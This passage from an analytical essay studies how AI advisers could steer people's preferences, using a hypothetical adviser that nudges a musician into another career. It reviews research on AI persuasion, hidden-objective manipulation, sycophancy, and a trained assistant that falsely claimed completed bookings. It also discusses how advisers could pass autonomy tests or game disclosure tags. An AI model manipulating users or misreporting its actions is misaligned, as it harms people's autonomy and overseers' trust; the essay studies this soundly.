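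Another of their examples has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. After it does so anyway, she is glad and wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would protect Bob from the influence and let the trainer nudge Diana, but any formula that uses only the numbers must give the same result for both. Carroll and colleagues accept that the numbers may leave something out, but doubt that anyone could record everything relevant in practice.

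Their cases are tiny and prove only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. They also concern what a system should aim at, whereas someone can apply a test of autonomy afterwards without rewarding the system for passing.

### Kanwal and Tran's constraints

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider ParetoUD too conservative, because inaction always satisfies it. They would let a system pursue a person's wellbeing within limits on how it changes the person. One limit is reflective endorsement:

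*D*(*τ*; *θ*ₜ) ≤ *ε*

Here *τ* is the whole interaction, *θ*ₜ is the person's preferences at the end of it, and *D* measures how much the person, with those preferences, would rather the interaction had gone differently. *D* must stay below a tolerance *ε*. Because the person judges the interaction by their final preferences, Bob the conspiracy theorist has no complaint and Mara has very little. Kanwal and Tran mention that one could require endorsement over a period instead, and say they use a fixed end point for simplicity. A longer period would help only if it included times before the influence had worked.

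They propose four other limits, which might catch what this one misses.

Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. An adviser that left Mara torn for months would violate it. But the adviser aims to keep its client contented, so it already has a reason to settle her conflicts, and the constraint adds a second one.

Epistemic integrity requires that, on average, a system not increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences. This is an obstacle in version B, where the selected facts leave Mara far too confident about the job, but whoever applied the constraint would need to know which facts the adviser left out. It is less of an obstacle in version A, where the adviser works mostly on how the job feels and what Mara thinks growing up involves.

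Under the empowerment principle, a system should preserve people's options while it is unsure what they want. This would protect Mara early on. But an adviser that makes her preferences firmer also makes them easier to infer, and the principle requires less of the adviser as it becomes more certain what she wants.

Bounded influence is the most promising of the four. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with their expected preferences under a baseline policy, and limits both the distance between them at any one time and the total over all periods. Suppose Mara would have stayed at 10 on her scale without the adviser, and the limit at any time is 5 points. The adviser's first step takes her to 15, which is allowed. A second step to 20 would put her 10 points from the baseline, which exceeds the limit. The eight small steps that passed Christman's 1991 test fail here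 because the formula measures distance from the baseline rather than from where Mara was three months ago.

Kanwal and Tran also describe this limit as a cap on the "single-step shift". A developer who therefore measured each step from Mara's previous position would allow all eight, and only the limit on the total could stop the adviser. Her distances from the baseline would be 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, which add up to 180, so any total limit below 180 would keep the adviser from finishing.

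Bounded influence therefore makes up for much of the weakness in reflective endorsement, provided that someone can specify the baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave both the baseline and the size of the limits open. They suggest that minimal intervention may suit some settings, and that a human tutor might be the right comparison in education. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people are already on a harmful course, such as addiction.

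### Asking before the change

People have preferences about how they change as well as about what they become. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these preference-change preferences. Someone might be happy to come to love opera by listening to it but object to coming to love it through subliminal messages.

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) use meta-preferences to criticise baselines. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them. A recommender that left people's tastes exactly as they would otherwise have been would deny this person a change they want. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should predict how a recommendation would change someone and ask permission before making it, much as film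 ratings warn viewers before they watch.

This asks the earlier self, so Bob can't approve his own conversion after he has been influenced. But Ashton and Franklin concede that the system could first change people's preferences about how their preferences change, and then get permission honestly. Mara's adviser does this when it teaches her to think of good advice as coaching. If it asks her permission before every small step, the previous steps have already changed her each time she answers. Ashton and Franklin think these higher-level preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but leave open how easily a system could shift them.

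Asking what Mara would want under ideal conditions doesn't avoid the problem. Franklin and his co-authors point out that people disagree about which conditions are ideal. Many would choose calm and full information, but some feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. An adviser could encourage Mara to believe she is most herself when she is exhausted after a bad rehearsal.

### What makes a condition resistant

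Most of the conditions that fail in these cases depend on a verdict the influencer can produce. A condition is harder to game if it depends on facts the influencer can't alter. The adviser can change what Mara wants today, but not what she wanted before she first opened the app. Garnett's recursive clause is harder to game because it traces her tolerance of the adviser's plan back to attitudes the adviser didn't produce.

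It also helps if the person judging is someone the influencer hasn't reached. The adviser has had two years to prepare Mara and may be able to tell her story in a way that satisfies her, but a stranger who reads the conversations hasn't had that preparation.

The other protection is to keep a test out of training. In the example with 1,000 policies, suppose the developer gives the winner a second test whose errors are independent of the first's. The winner's expected score on it is 2.3, which is its true autonomy, and the drop from 4.6 shows how much of the first score was error. If the developer had instead selected on the average of the two tests, the winner's autonomy would have been slightly higher, about 2.6, but its average score would have been about 4.0. The second test would have improved the choice, but the winner's score on it would have overstated its autonomy. Rejecting advisers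 that fail the second test and training new ones until one passes has the same effect.

A test kept out of training can reveal an error in the training tests only if it doesn't make the same error. If the adviser has really brought Mara to approve of the job, she will say so to any interviewer, and a second survey of her approval will be wrong in the same way as the first. The second test would have to examine something else, such as what the adviser did in the month when Mara became interested in teaching.

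### Earlier wishes and independent advisers

Before meeting the adviser, Mara could have written down what she wanted and how she was willing to change. That record would protect her from the adviser better than her present approval does, because the adviser could not have influenced what she wrote before they met.

Holding people to a record of their past values risks locking them into those values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people whose AI assistants pull them back towards such a record while their living conditions keep changing. They find that a pull of fixed strength can keep individuals and whole groups from adapting in time. In their model, people use an assistant as long as it agrees with them, so both can be equally out of date without anyone noticing. For Mara, the recorded instruction "never let me give up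 music" could become a burden if she had a child or injured her wrist.

A record about methods would restrict her less. She could write that she is willing to give up music, but not on the advice of anyone who gains from her decision. That would rule out the adviser's influence in versions A and B and leave her free to change for other reasons. Version C would be harder to decide, because an operator that scores its adviser on her wellbeing may still profit from keeping her as a client.

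Somebody must also be able to cancel the record. If Mara can do it at any time, the adviser only has to persuade her to cancel it. If she can't, she is bound by what she wanted when she was younger. A waiting period of several months would make persuasion harder, though not for an influencer that has two years. The record is also unreliable if the person had already been influenced when she made it. Carroll and colleagues note that asking people again at intervals doesn't undo lock-in, because someone whom a system has already changed may ask to stay that way. A person who has talked to AI advisers since childhood may have no earlier, uninfluenced preferences to record.

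Independent advisers avoid some of these problems because they can take an injured wrist into account. Suppose five people review Mara's decision, and each has an even chance of noticing the steering. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it about 3% of the time. But if the same AI adviser has persuaded the reviewers that sensible adults give up music, all five may miss it half the time, as often as a single reviewer would. Independent advisers become harder to find as more people use the same few AI systems.

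Human review takes time and money, and the reviewers know Mara less well than the adviser does. They also have interests of their own; her old music teacher, for example, would lose a pupil. Reviewers may also object because they think the job is a poor choice, which brings back the paternalism of strong conditions on content. Asking them whether someone chose the influence for its result, rather than whether the result is good, would reduce this danger. And if the operator retrains its adviser every time the reviewers object, it will end up with one they don't object to, whether or not the steering has stopped.

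### Inaction baselines and limits on influence

An inaction baseline can distinguish Mara from the musician who moves just as far because she has had a child, which a limit on total change cannot do. The musician would have moved without any adviser, so her distance from the baseline is 0. Mara would have stayed near 10 without the adviser, so hers is about 40.

Nobody can observe what Mara would have become without the adviser, but an assessor could estimate it from similar musicians who don't use one, as long as enough of them exist and the adviser hasn't influenced them indirectly. If the adviser has already changed what Mara's friends think of music as a career, an assessor who excludes only its conversations with Mara from the baseline will count part of its influence as natural.

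The distance also depends on what counts as inaction. If inaction means silence, Mara's distance is 40. If it means advice from a competing company's adviser, who would have steered her to 45, her distance is 5, which a limit of 5 points would allow.

A baseline can also miss steering altogether. Suppose Mara would have come to want the job anyway after a bad year on tour, but the adviser steered her there first. Her distance is 0, although the adviser chose the outcome and would have corrected her if she had gone another way. Such a condition detects influence that changes what people end up wanting, which is only part of what Garnett and Klenk object to.

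Limits on influence need a baseline too, and they work best when they apply to each person separately. If a developer limits only the average across clients, an adviser could move one client in 100 by 40 points, leave the rest alone, and shift the average by only 0.4 points. Kwa and his co-authors prove a similar result for a common safeguard in chatbot training, a penalty on the average divergence of the system's behaviour from an earlier model's. If errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a system can keep that average tiny and still get an enormous score from rare, extreme behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same problem, adds that an observer might struggle to tell such a system from the original because the two behave alike nearly all the time.

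The post suggests capping how much more likely any single action can become. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* says this still produces some benefit where the average penalty fails. In Mara's case, the cap would have to cover whole conversations. If the adviser may make each message up to ten times as likely as an ordinary adviser would, a particular series of three messages can become a thousand times as likely, and the adviser sends far more than three messages in two years.

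Even a strict limit leaves the influencer some choice. If a musician is at 48 and would leave music at 50, a shift of 2 points changes her career. The limit would also stop a therapist from helping a client who wants to give up drinking, because it restricts change in any direction. An exception for changes that people request beforehand would solve the therapist's problem, but it would give the operator a reason to collect such requests when clients sign up.

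## What AI systems have been observed to do

Mara's adviser moves her 40 points along her scale in two years and leaves her glad about it. The experiments described here are much more modest, and most consist of a single conversation between an AI system and a paid volunteer. They can still test parts of the premise that an influencer could be this capable: that AI systems can change what people believe and choose, that the change lasts, that training on human approval produces steering nobody asked for, and that people approve of the result. The evidence is strong that AI changes beliefs and choices, but thinner for the rest. Researchers have mostly measured approval as satisfaction with a conversation.

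### Changing beliefs and choices

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and people rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people almost 12 points further than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations took nine minutes on average and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

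Models instructed to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could, while some subtler psychological strategies did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. This small effect counts against the part of Mara's story in which the adviser's detailed knowledge of her makes it powerful. But the models in the experiment had at most a person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and nine demographic and political facts, which is far less than Mara reveals in two years.

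The researchers also built a small version of the adviser's training. They trained a model to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion, generated at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to change it most. This added about 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models and 0.6 to that of commercial ones. So selecting messages for their effect works, but in this form it adds little. The method also scores one reply at a time, so it would miss a plan whose effect appears only months later.

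*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Some came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table gives the average change of opinion compared with a neutral chat.

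| Persuader | Points moved |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without that limit and about 12 with it. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. An influencer who sticks to the truth, as in version B, may therefore lose little persuasive power.

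The AI also changed what people did. In the last experiment, it competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The money was real, but the stakes were much smaller than in a decision such as giving up a career.

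In these experiments the persuader argued openly for a position, but Mara doesn't know her adviser's aim. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested hidden aims. In the study, 233 people rated the options in imaginary financial or emotional dilemmas, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They then talked the problem over with an AI agent and rated the options again. When the agent had a hidden objective, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial cases and 42% of the emotional ones. With a neutral agent, the emotional figure was 13%, and the paper gives the financial figure as 28% in one place and 36% in another. Giving the agent a list of established psychological tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched.

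### Whether manipulative techniques predict the effect

The largest of these studies of covert aims is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). It reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on questions about public policy, investments and health supplements. Some participants read cards that favoured one side. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal and was told not to deceive them. A third group talked to the same model with the same kind of goal, but it was told to use manipulative techniques such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt.

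In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not. It changed people's minds, and got them to agree to sign petitions, about equally often either way. Both groups changed more than the people who read the cards, although the cards were also one-sided. How often a model used manipulative techniques therefore didn't reliably predict its effect. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, while disparaging other groups and raising doubts about a person's surroundings were associated with larger ones. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting.

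In two exceptions, the model with manipulative instructions strengthened more people's existing beliefs about investments and reversed more people's beliefs about supplements. But Akbulut and her co-authors counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell whether more manipulation caused these exceptions. On supplements, the model without those instructions strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

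*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in everyday advice. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o questions such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive, such as selling something or making the person more dependent on it. In others its hidden aim was benevolent, or it had none. Four existing methods of detecting manipulation in text failed to predict how far people's beliefs moved. Language models that tried to predict the change directly did better, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. These correlations account for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation, so an influencer could use such predictions but would often be wrong about an individual. Mara's adviser can partly make up for these errors by watching how she reacts and trying again.

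These results are a problem for procedural tests that, like Dworkin's, rule out particular methods of influence. If a model that avoids most manipulative techniques influences people about as much as one that uses them freely, an influencer loses little by using only the methods such a test allows.

### How long the change lasts

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. In September 2026, they again contacted participants from their newer experiments, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. Participants in the fundraising experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation,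 which had no detectable effect on how much they gave this time.

The effect of one conversation therefore mostly wears off, but an adviser can have hundreds of them. Suppose Mara had one such conversation a month for two years, and each left a shift of 1.9 points after the rest of its effect wore off. If these shifts added up, they would move her about 46 points, slightly more than the adviser needs. If each conversation only renewed the effect of the one before, she might never move much further than a single conversation would move her. The experiments don't show which is closer to the truth, and Hackenburg and his co-authors list repeated conversations as a question for future work.

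Other differences between Mara and these participants could make influence on her stronger or weaker. An opinion about government policy may fade because nothing in the person's life depends on it, whereas a job comes with a salary and colleagues that help to keep Mara in it. But she has cared about music for years and probably has firmer views on it than most participants had on the policies. Paid volunteers also stay for conversations that other people might abandon after a minute. However, Mara has come to trust her adviser, whereas the participants were talking to a stranger.

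### Steering that nobody asked for

In most of these experiments, someone told the model what outcome to aim for, whereas Mara's adviser learned to steer her only because doing so raised its score.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which a small language model that already had safety training was trained further to get positive feedback from simulated users. One version, a booking assistant whose booking tool kept failing, learned to tell users falsely that it had made the booking, or to talk them out of the trip. Another, acting as a therapist, learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who liked to hear it. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful behaviour, the model learned to recognise them from their background and treated nearly everyone else properly. Removing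 bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

The researchers had written the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results show that training can find and exploit a weakness in people's approval where one exists, but not how common such weaknesses are. Later work has looked for them in real systems and ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it described as "noticeably more sycophantic" (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026, *The AI's Poker Face*). Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with or flatter its users when it shouldn't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training a system to score well on learned human preferences increases its agreement with users' false beliefs when the replies that agree tend to get the highest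 scores.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined how far people prefer agreement, using three large collections of human ratings of chatbot replies. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The difference was often largest where the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate.

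This weakens the simple explanation that people train chatbots to flatter them, but it doesn't remove the problem. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in the collection based on public votes and slightly negative in the collection that sampled raters from five countries. The choice of raters and their instructions may therefore matter a great deal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models and found that putting a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, and Mara's adviser has a much fuller profile of her than the ones used in that test.

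Agreement steers a person when the system gives it selectively. A merely sycophantic adviser would have told Mara at the start that music was a wonderful plan, whereas her adviser grows warmer each time she sounds practical. Training would favour selective agreement if the reward depended on where the person ends up, as a placement score does. The evidence from real ratings and products is mainly about sycophancy, and the clearest case here of steering learned from approval is still the simulation by Williams and his co-authors.

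A system can also influence people in a direction nobody chose. Frantzi and colleagues ran an experiment with 616 people, most of whom spent about ten minutes talking aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. Participants marked on an 11-point scale, before and after, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. A model told to maintain that feminism hadn't gone far enough moved people 0.96 points that way, and a model told to maintain the opposite moved them 0.38 points the other way. A model with no assigned position still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The experiment can't show whether training on approval caused this leaning, and it covered only one topic.

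### Whether people approve afterwards

The best field evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their own value judgments or lead to actions that don't fit their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the kind Mara has with her adviser.

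Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For each of the three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. So did conversations in which the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or accepted judgments that weren't their own. But part of this difference comes from the method, because regret was one of the signs used to classify those cases.

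Later in the conversation, some users who had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted wrote things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. But most of those who had come to believe in conspiracies or other distorted accounts of reality went on believing them, even after ending relationships or losing money. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they missed anyone who had regrets a month later and never told Claude.

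Training on users' ratings could encourage disempowering answers, so Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people prefer, on 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers. Choosing the reply it scored highest out of as many as 32 neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering answers much.

People can also like an agent that is working against them. In the experiment with hidden objectives, the manipulative agents often led participants to a worse choice, yet 76% to 87% of participants called these agents helpful, compared with 87% to 98% for the neutral agent. Sabour and colleagues describe these rates as comparable, but in the financial cases, the agent with psychological tactics scored almost 19 points lower than the neutral one, and 29% of the people who talked to it mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

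Satisfaction and influence can have different causes. Sycophancy was almost universal in the conversations about feminism. When it occurred, people felt more in agreement with the model, more pleased and more persuaded, but Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and how far opinions actually moved. This evidence is limited because so few conversations were free of sycophancy. The margin of error allows an effect of about half a point in either direction, more than the model moved people when it had no assigned position. If the result holds up, an influencer could use arguments to change someone's mind and flattery to make the experience pleasant.

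People give a thumbs up to a conversation and a helpfulness rating to an adviser. Endorsement in Frankfurt's sense is about a person's own desire, so none of these measures captures it. Someone could enjoy every conversation with the adviser and still wish they didn't want the job, or dislike the adviser and be wholehearted about wanting the job.

### An experiment on endorsement

Researchers could test this with people who are undecided between two ways of spending their free time, such as learning an instrument and joining a running club. Each participant would talk to an AI adviser twice a week for six months. One group's adviser would try to make them want music, another's would try to make them want running, and a third group's would favor neither. Interviewers who didn't know which adviser a person had would then ask what the person wanted, whether they wanted that desire to move them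 to act, and whether they felt inclined to reconsider. They would also give everyone good reasons for the other option, to see whether anyone responded to them, and repeat the interview six months after the last conversation.

The main result would be the share of each group who both want music and approve of wanting it. Suppose this is 60% in the group steered towards music, 40% in the group with the neutral adviser and 20% in the group steered towards running. Steering would then have produced or prevented an endorsed desire, depending on the adviser's aim. That would support the argument's third premise, at least for hobbies. If people came to want music but stayed torn about it, the influencer would have failed the endorsement test. About 95 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference between 40% and 60% four times out of five.

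To apply Christman's later test, the study would need one more step, in which participants read an accurate account of how their adviser influenced them and then say whether they still accept the desire. It would also need participants who agree beforehand to let an adviser steer them in a direction they don't know. Few people should agree to that for anything as important as a career, and those who do would differ from Mara, who was never asked.

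## Whether disclosing influence protects people

Telling Mara how her adviser works looks like a simple way to protect her. Nobody would have to decide which of her preferences are really hers or overrule any of them, and she could use the information however she liked.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

The philosophical case for disclosure comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count an influence as hidden if the target isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. A person who knows that somebody wants her to do something can weigh that fact when deciding whether to go along with it, but if she doesn't know, part of what moves her is left out of her deliberation.

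This view explains why people feel manipulated when they discover the influence, even if the decision was a good one. It also separates manipulation from coercion, which works only if the victim notices it, as when a robber shows a gun. Klenk, who rejects the view, regards this as the most important point in its favour.

The view doesn't require people to understand every cause of what they do. A graphic warning on a cigarette packet works partly through disgust, but smokers can easily guess who put it there and why. Mara's guess about her adviser is wrong, because she assumes something called an adviser is trying to advise her. If Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum are right, correcting that assumption would end the manipulation.

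### Influence that works in the open

People commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulation, even though they are hard not to notice. Klenk borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels, though she may know exactly what he is doing. Another of Klenk's examples involves Zaire, an expert in online marketing who hasn't planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She already knows why she is seeing them, so she could not have learned anything new from a notice on them. She tries to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to doubt her decision.

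A defender of the definition can answer that open pressure isn't manipulation. If Janice couldn't resist, her father coerced her, and if she could, she gave in to a bad reason. This answer keeps the definition intact but weakens the case for disclosure, because it means people can know about an influence and still give in to it.

Another reply is that the intention can be hidden even when the influence is obvious. Bělohrad holds a view of this kind, and Gregory Whitfield requires only that manipulators use methods that make their intentions deniable. The Stanford Encyclopedia says this may not cover every case, since teenagers who press a classmate to smoke plainly want him to smoke. The reply does fit Mara's case, though. She may well notice that her adviser is warm and likes the idea of the job, but she takes this for concern about her.

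Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride has not manipulated the buyer if the buyer happens to see through it. Whether manipulation took place would then depend on the buyer's luck. Klenk worries that this shifts responsibility to targets, who would seem to have a duty to notice whatever influence they could, and that governments would find it easier to educate the public than to restrict companies. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would avoid most of this, but Klenk notes that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reject that option. The same worry applies to disclosure as a policy, because once the operator has published a notice, it can say that Mara was warned.

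*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to the three philosophers, argues that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. If so, disclosure might also end manipulation without doing much about a loss of autonomy. How much disclosure helps would then depend on what people learn from it and what they can do about it. An influencer could disclose that it is an AI, that it is trying to persuade, which techniques it uses, what its operator scores it on, or what it has chosen not to say.

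### That the speaker is an AI

Mara already knows that her adviser is an AI, so this disclosure would not help her. It could help someone reading comments online, who might otherwise mistake a thousand messages from one system for the views of a thousand people.

Labels on single messages seem to do little to reduce persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from July 2024 with 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing. The messages moved people's support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of those given the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the label did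 not significantly change their support, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it. Compared with no label, the AI label changed support by an estimated 0.11 points, with a margin of error of slightly less than 2 points either way.

In this case the label changed what people knew but had little other effect, except that older readers' views moved less when they thought an AI had written the message than when they thought a person had. Few people have firm views on the policies tested, and the label praised the AI as an expert, so a plainer label on a more personal message might work differently. Gallegos and colleagues suspect that labels do especially little to weaken factual arguments, because these are credible whoever makes them. If so, the adviser in version B of Mara's story, who uses only true facts, would be particularly hard to counter with a label.

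Warmth may survive disclosure for a different reason. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that people who are properly informed about a social robot may still be unable to resist forming a relationship with it, just as they become attached to film characters they know don't exist. Much of their argument concerns robots with bodies, which tend to provoke stronger reactions than characters on a screen. But they mention Replika, a companion chatbot whose users knew it was software. When its maker removed erotic conversation in 2023, users were so distressed that the company posted suicide prevention information.

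### That it is trying to persuade

If the adviser told Mara in the first week that it wanted her to take a job with the partner firm, she could discount what it said about the firm, ask a musician for a second opinion, or find another adviser. She could do much less if it told her only that it was an AI.

The adviser can be honest about its aim and still steer Mara, partly because honesty earns trust. In the third month it might tell her that one of the firm's vacancies would bore her, and add that it loses a placement by saying so. Both statements could be true. But the operator scores it only on placements that last, and Mara would soon have left a boring job, so the warning barely affects its score. It still gives her evidence that the adviser puts her interests before its own. A robot in one of the studies that Berzuk and colleagues cite used a cruder version of this method. It told people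 its own "secrets" first to get them to reveal intimate information.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2005 and 2013 on human advisers who disclose a conflict of interest. Disclosure sometimes backfired. People could still give biased advice too much weight, or feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted, since refusing it may feel like accusing the adviser of bias. After two years of help, Mara might find it ungrateful to turn down the one thing her adviser had admitted it wanted.

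### Which technique it is using

The best evidence for disclosure comes from the experiment in the same October 2026 paper by Smith and colleagues. They had 488 Americans seek everyday advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a tagged reply to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve.

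| Measure | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in belief towards the chatbot's aim (100-point scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Increase in confidence in that belief (100-point scale) | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Trust in its good intentions (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 3.5 |

Disclosure reduced the shift in belief by 78%. It also made people less willing to act on the advice, by about half a standard deviation, and lowered their opinion of the chatbot even more. Nobody had to act on the advice during the study, so the results show that disclosure affected beliefs and intentions as well as awareness, but they don't show whether it changed behaviour.

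People who saw the disclosures offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. But these figures cover whole conversations of about eight messages, and the disclosures appeared only after the third reply, so the figures probably understate how much people resisted once they had been warned.

The interface disclosed techniques and incentives together, so we can't tell from the experiment which caused the effect. Participants who had just read a warning about manipulation may also have been reluctant to report that they had changed their minds. A more serious limitation is that DISARM's labels came from the chatbot itself. Before each reply, the chatbot privately recorded which tactic it would use and why, and the interface displayed this record. Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics without the record, but two of them who labelled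 100 replies agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. So disclosure worked well when the influencer accurately reported its own tactics. Mara's adviser has every reason not to do that, and nobody yet has a reliable way to identify the tactics from the text.

Even an adviser that reported its tactics accurately could choose tactics that don't appear on anyone's list. In the study by Akbulut and her co-authors, a model that rarely used manipulative techniques changed people's minds about policy as often as one told to use them. Tags on single replies would also miss most of what happens in version A. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that the harm in emotionally responsive AI systems usually develops over the course of a relationship and isn't visible in any one response. Each warm reply the adviser gives Mara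 after she has said something practical is kind and appropriate, but the adviser steers her by being less warm at other times. DISARM's summary of the whole conversation wouldn't reveal this either, because it counts only tagged replies.

The adviser could even exploit the tags. Every few weeks it might admit to something minor, such as having appealed to Mara's fear of debt, and tell her to ignore the remark. She would then reasonably believe that it tells her when it is pressing her, and she would be less wary when it gave no warning. People also get used to warnings, so a notice that startles a volunteer in a half-hour study may have little effect after two years.

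### What its operator scores it on

If Mara knew the scoring rule, she could predict the direction of the adviser's influence even without noticing any particular tactic. She could then consult someone whose income doesn't depend on her decision. She would also have a reason to ask why the conversation kept returning to money after bad rehearsals.

An operator can describe the rule accurately and make it sound like a promise: "We reward our adviser when clients find work with our partner and stay in it." Most people would like a job they want to stay in. This description leaves out that the adviser can also succeed by changing what clients want, and the operator may not know that it does. The rule describes what training rewarded, not the habits it produced, and Mara can't run the kind of audit needed to find those out. Even complete knowledge of an influencer's policy gives limited protection.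 In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor chose his investigation, and the prosecutor still doubles his convictions.

The timing of disclosure matters a good deal. If Mara learned the rule in the first week, she would judge it by values the adviser hasn't influenced. Two years later, when coaching has become her model of good advice, she may see nothing wrong with it. An operator that had to disclose the rule but could choose when would benefit from waiting.

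### What it has chosen not to say

In version B, the adviser influences Mara by selecting facts, so she would gain most from seeing what it left out. But it can't tell her everything in two years, so it would also have to choose which omissions to list. It could hide the important omissions among several hundred trivial ones, or offer a short list that looks complete.

The short list can leave her worse off than no list at all. In the earlier example of ten facts, Mara has heard the five that each double the odds in favour of the job but not the five that halve them. Suppose she suspects this and goes back to even odds. The adviser then says that, in fairness, it should mention two drawbacks. If she takes these to be the only ones, the odds become

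2⁵ × (½)² = 8 to 1,

a probability of about 89%. Everything the adviser has told her is true, and she now thinks she has heard both sides. Her suspicion protected her better than the partial disclosure did.

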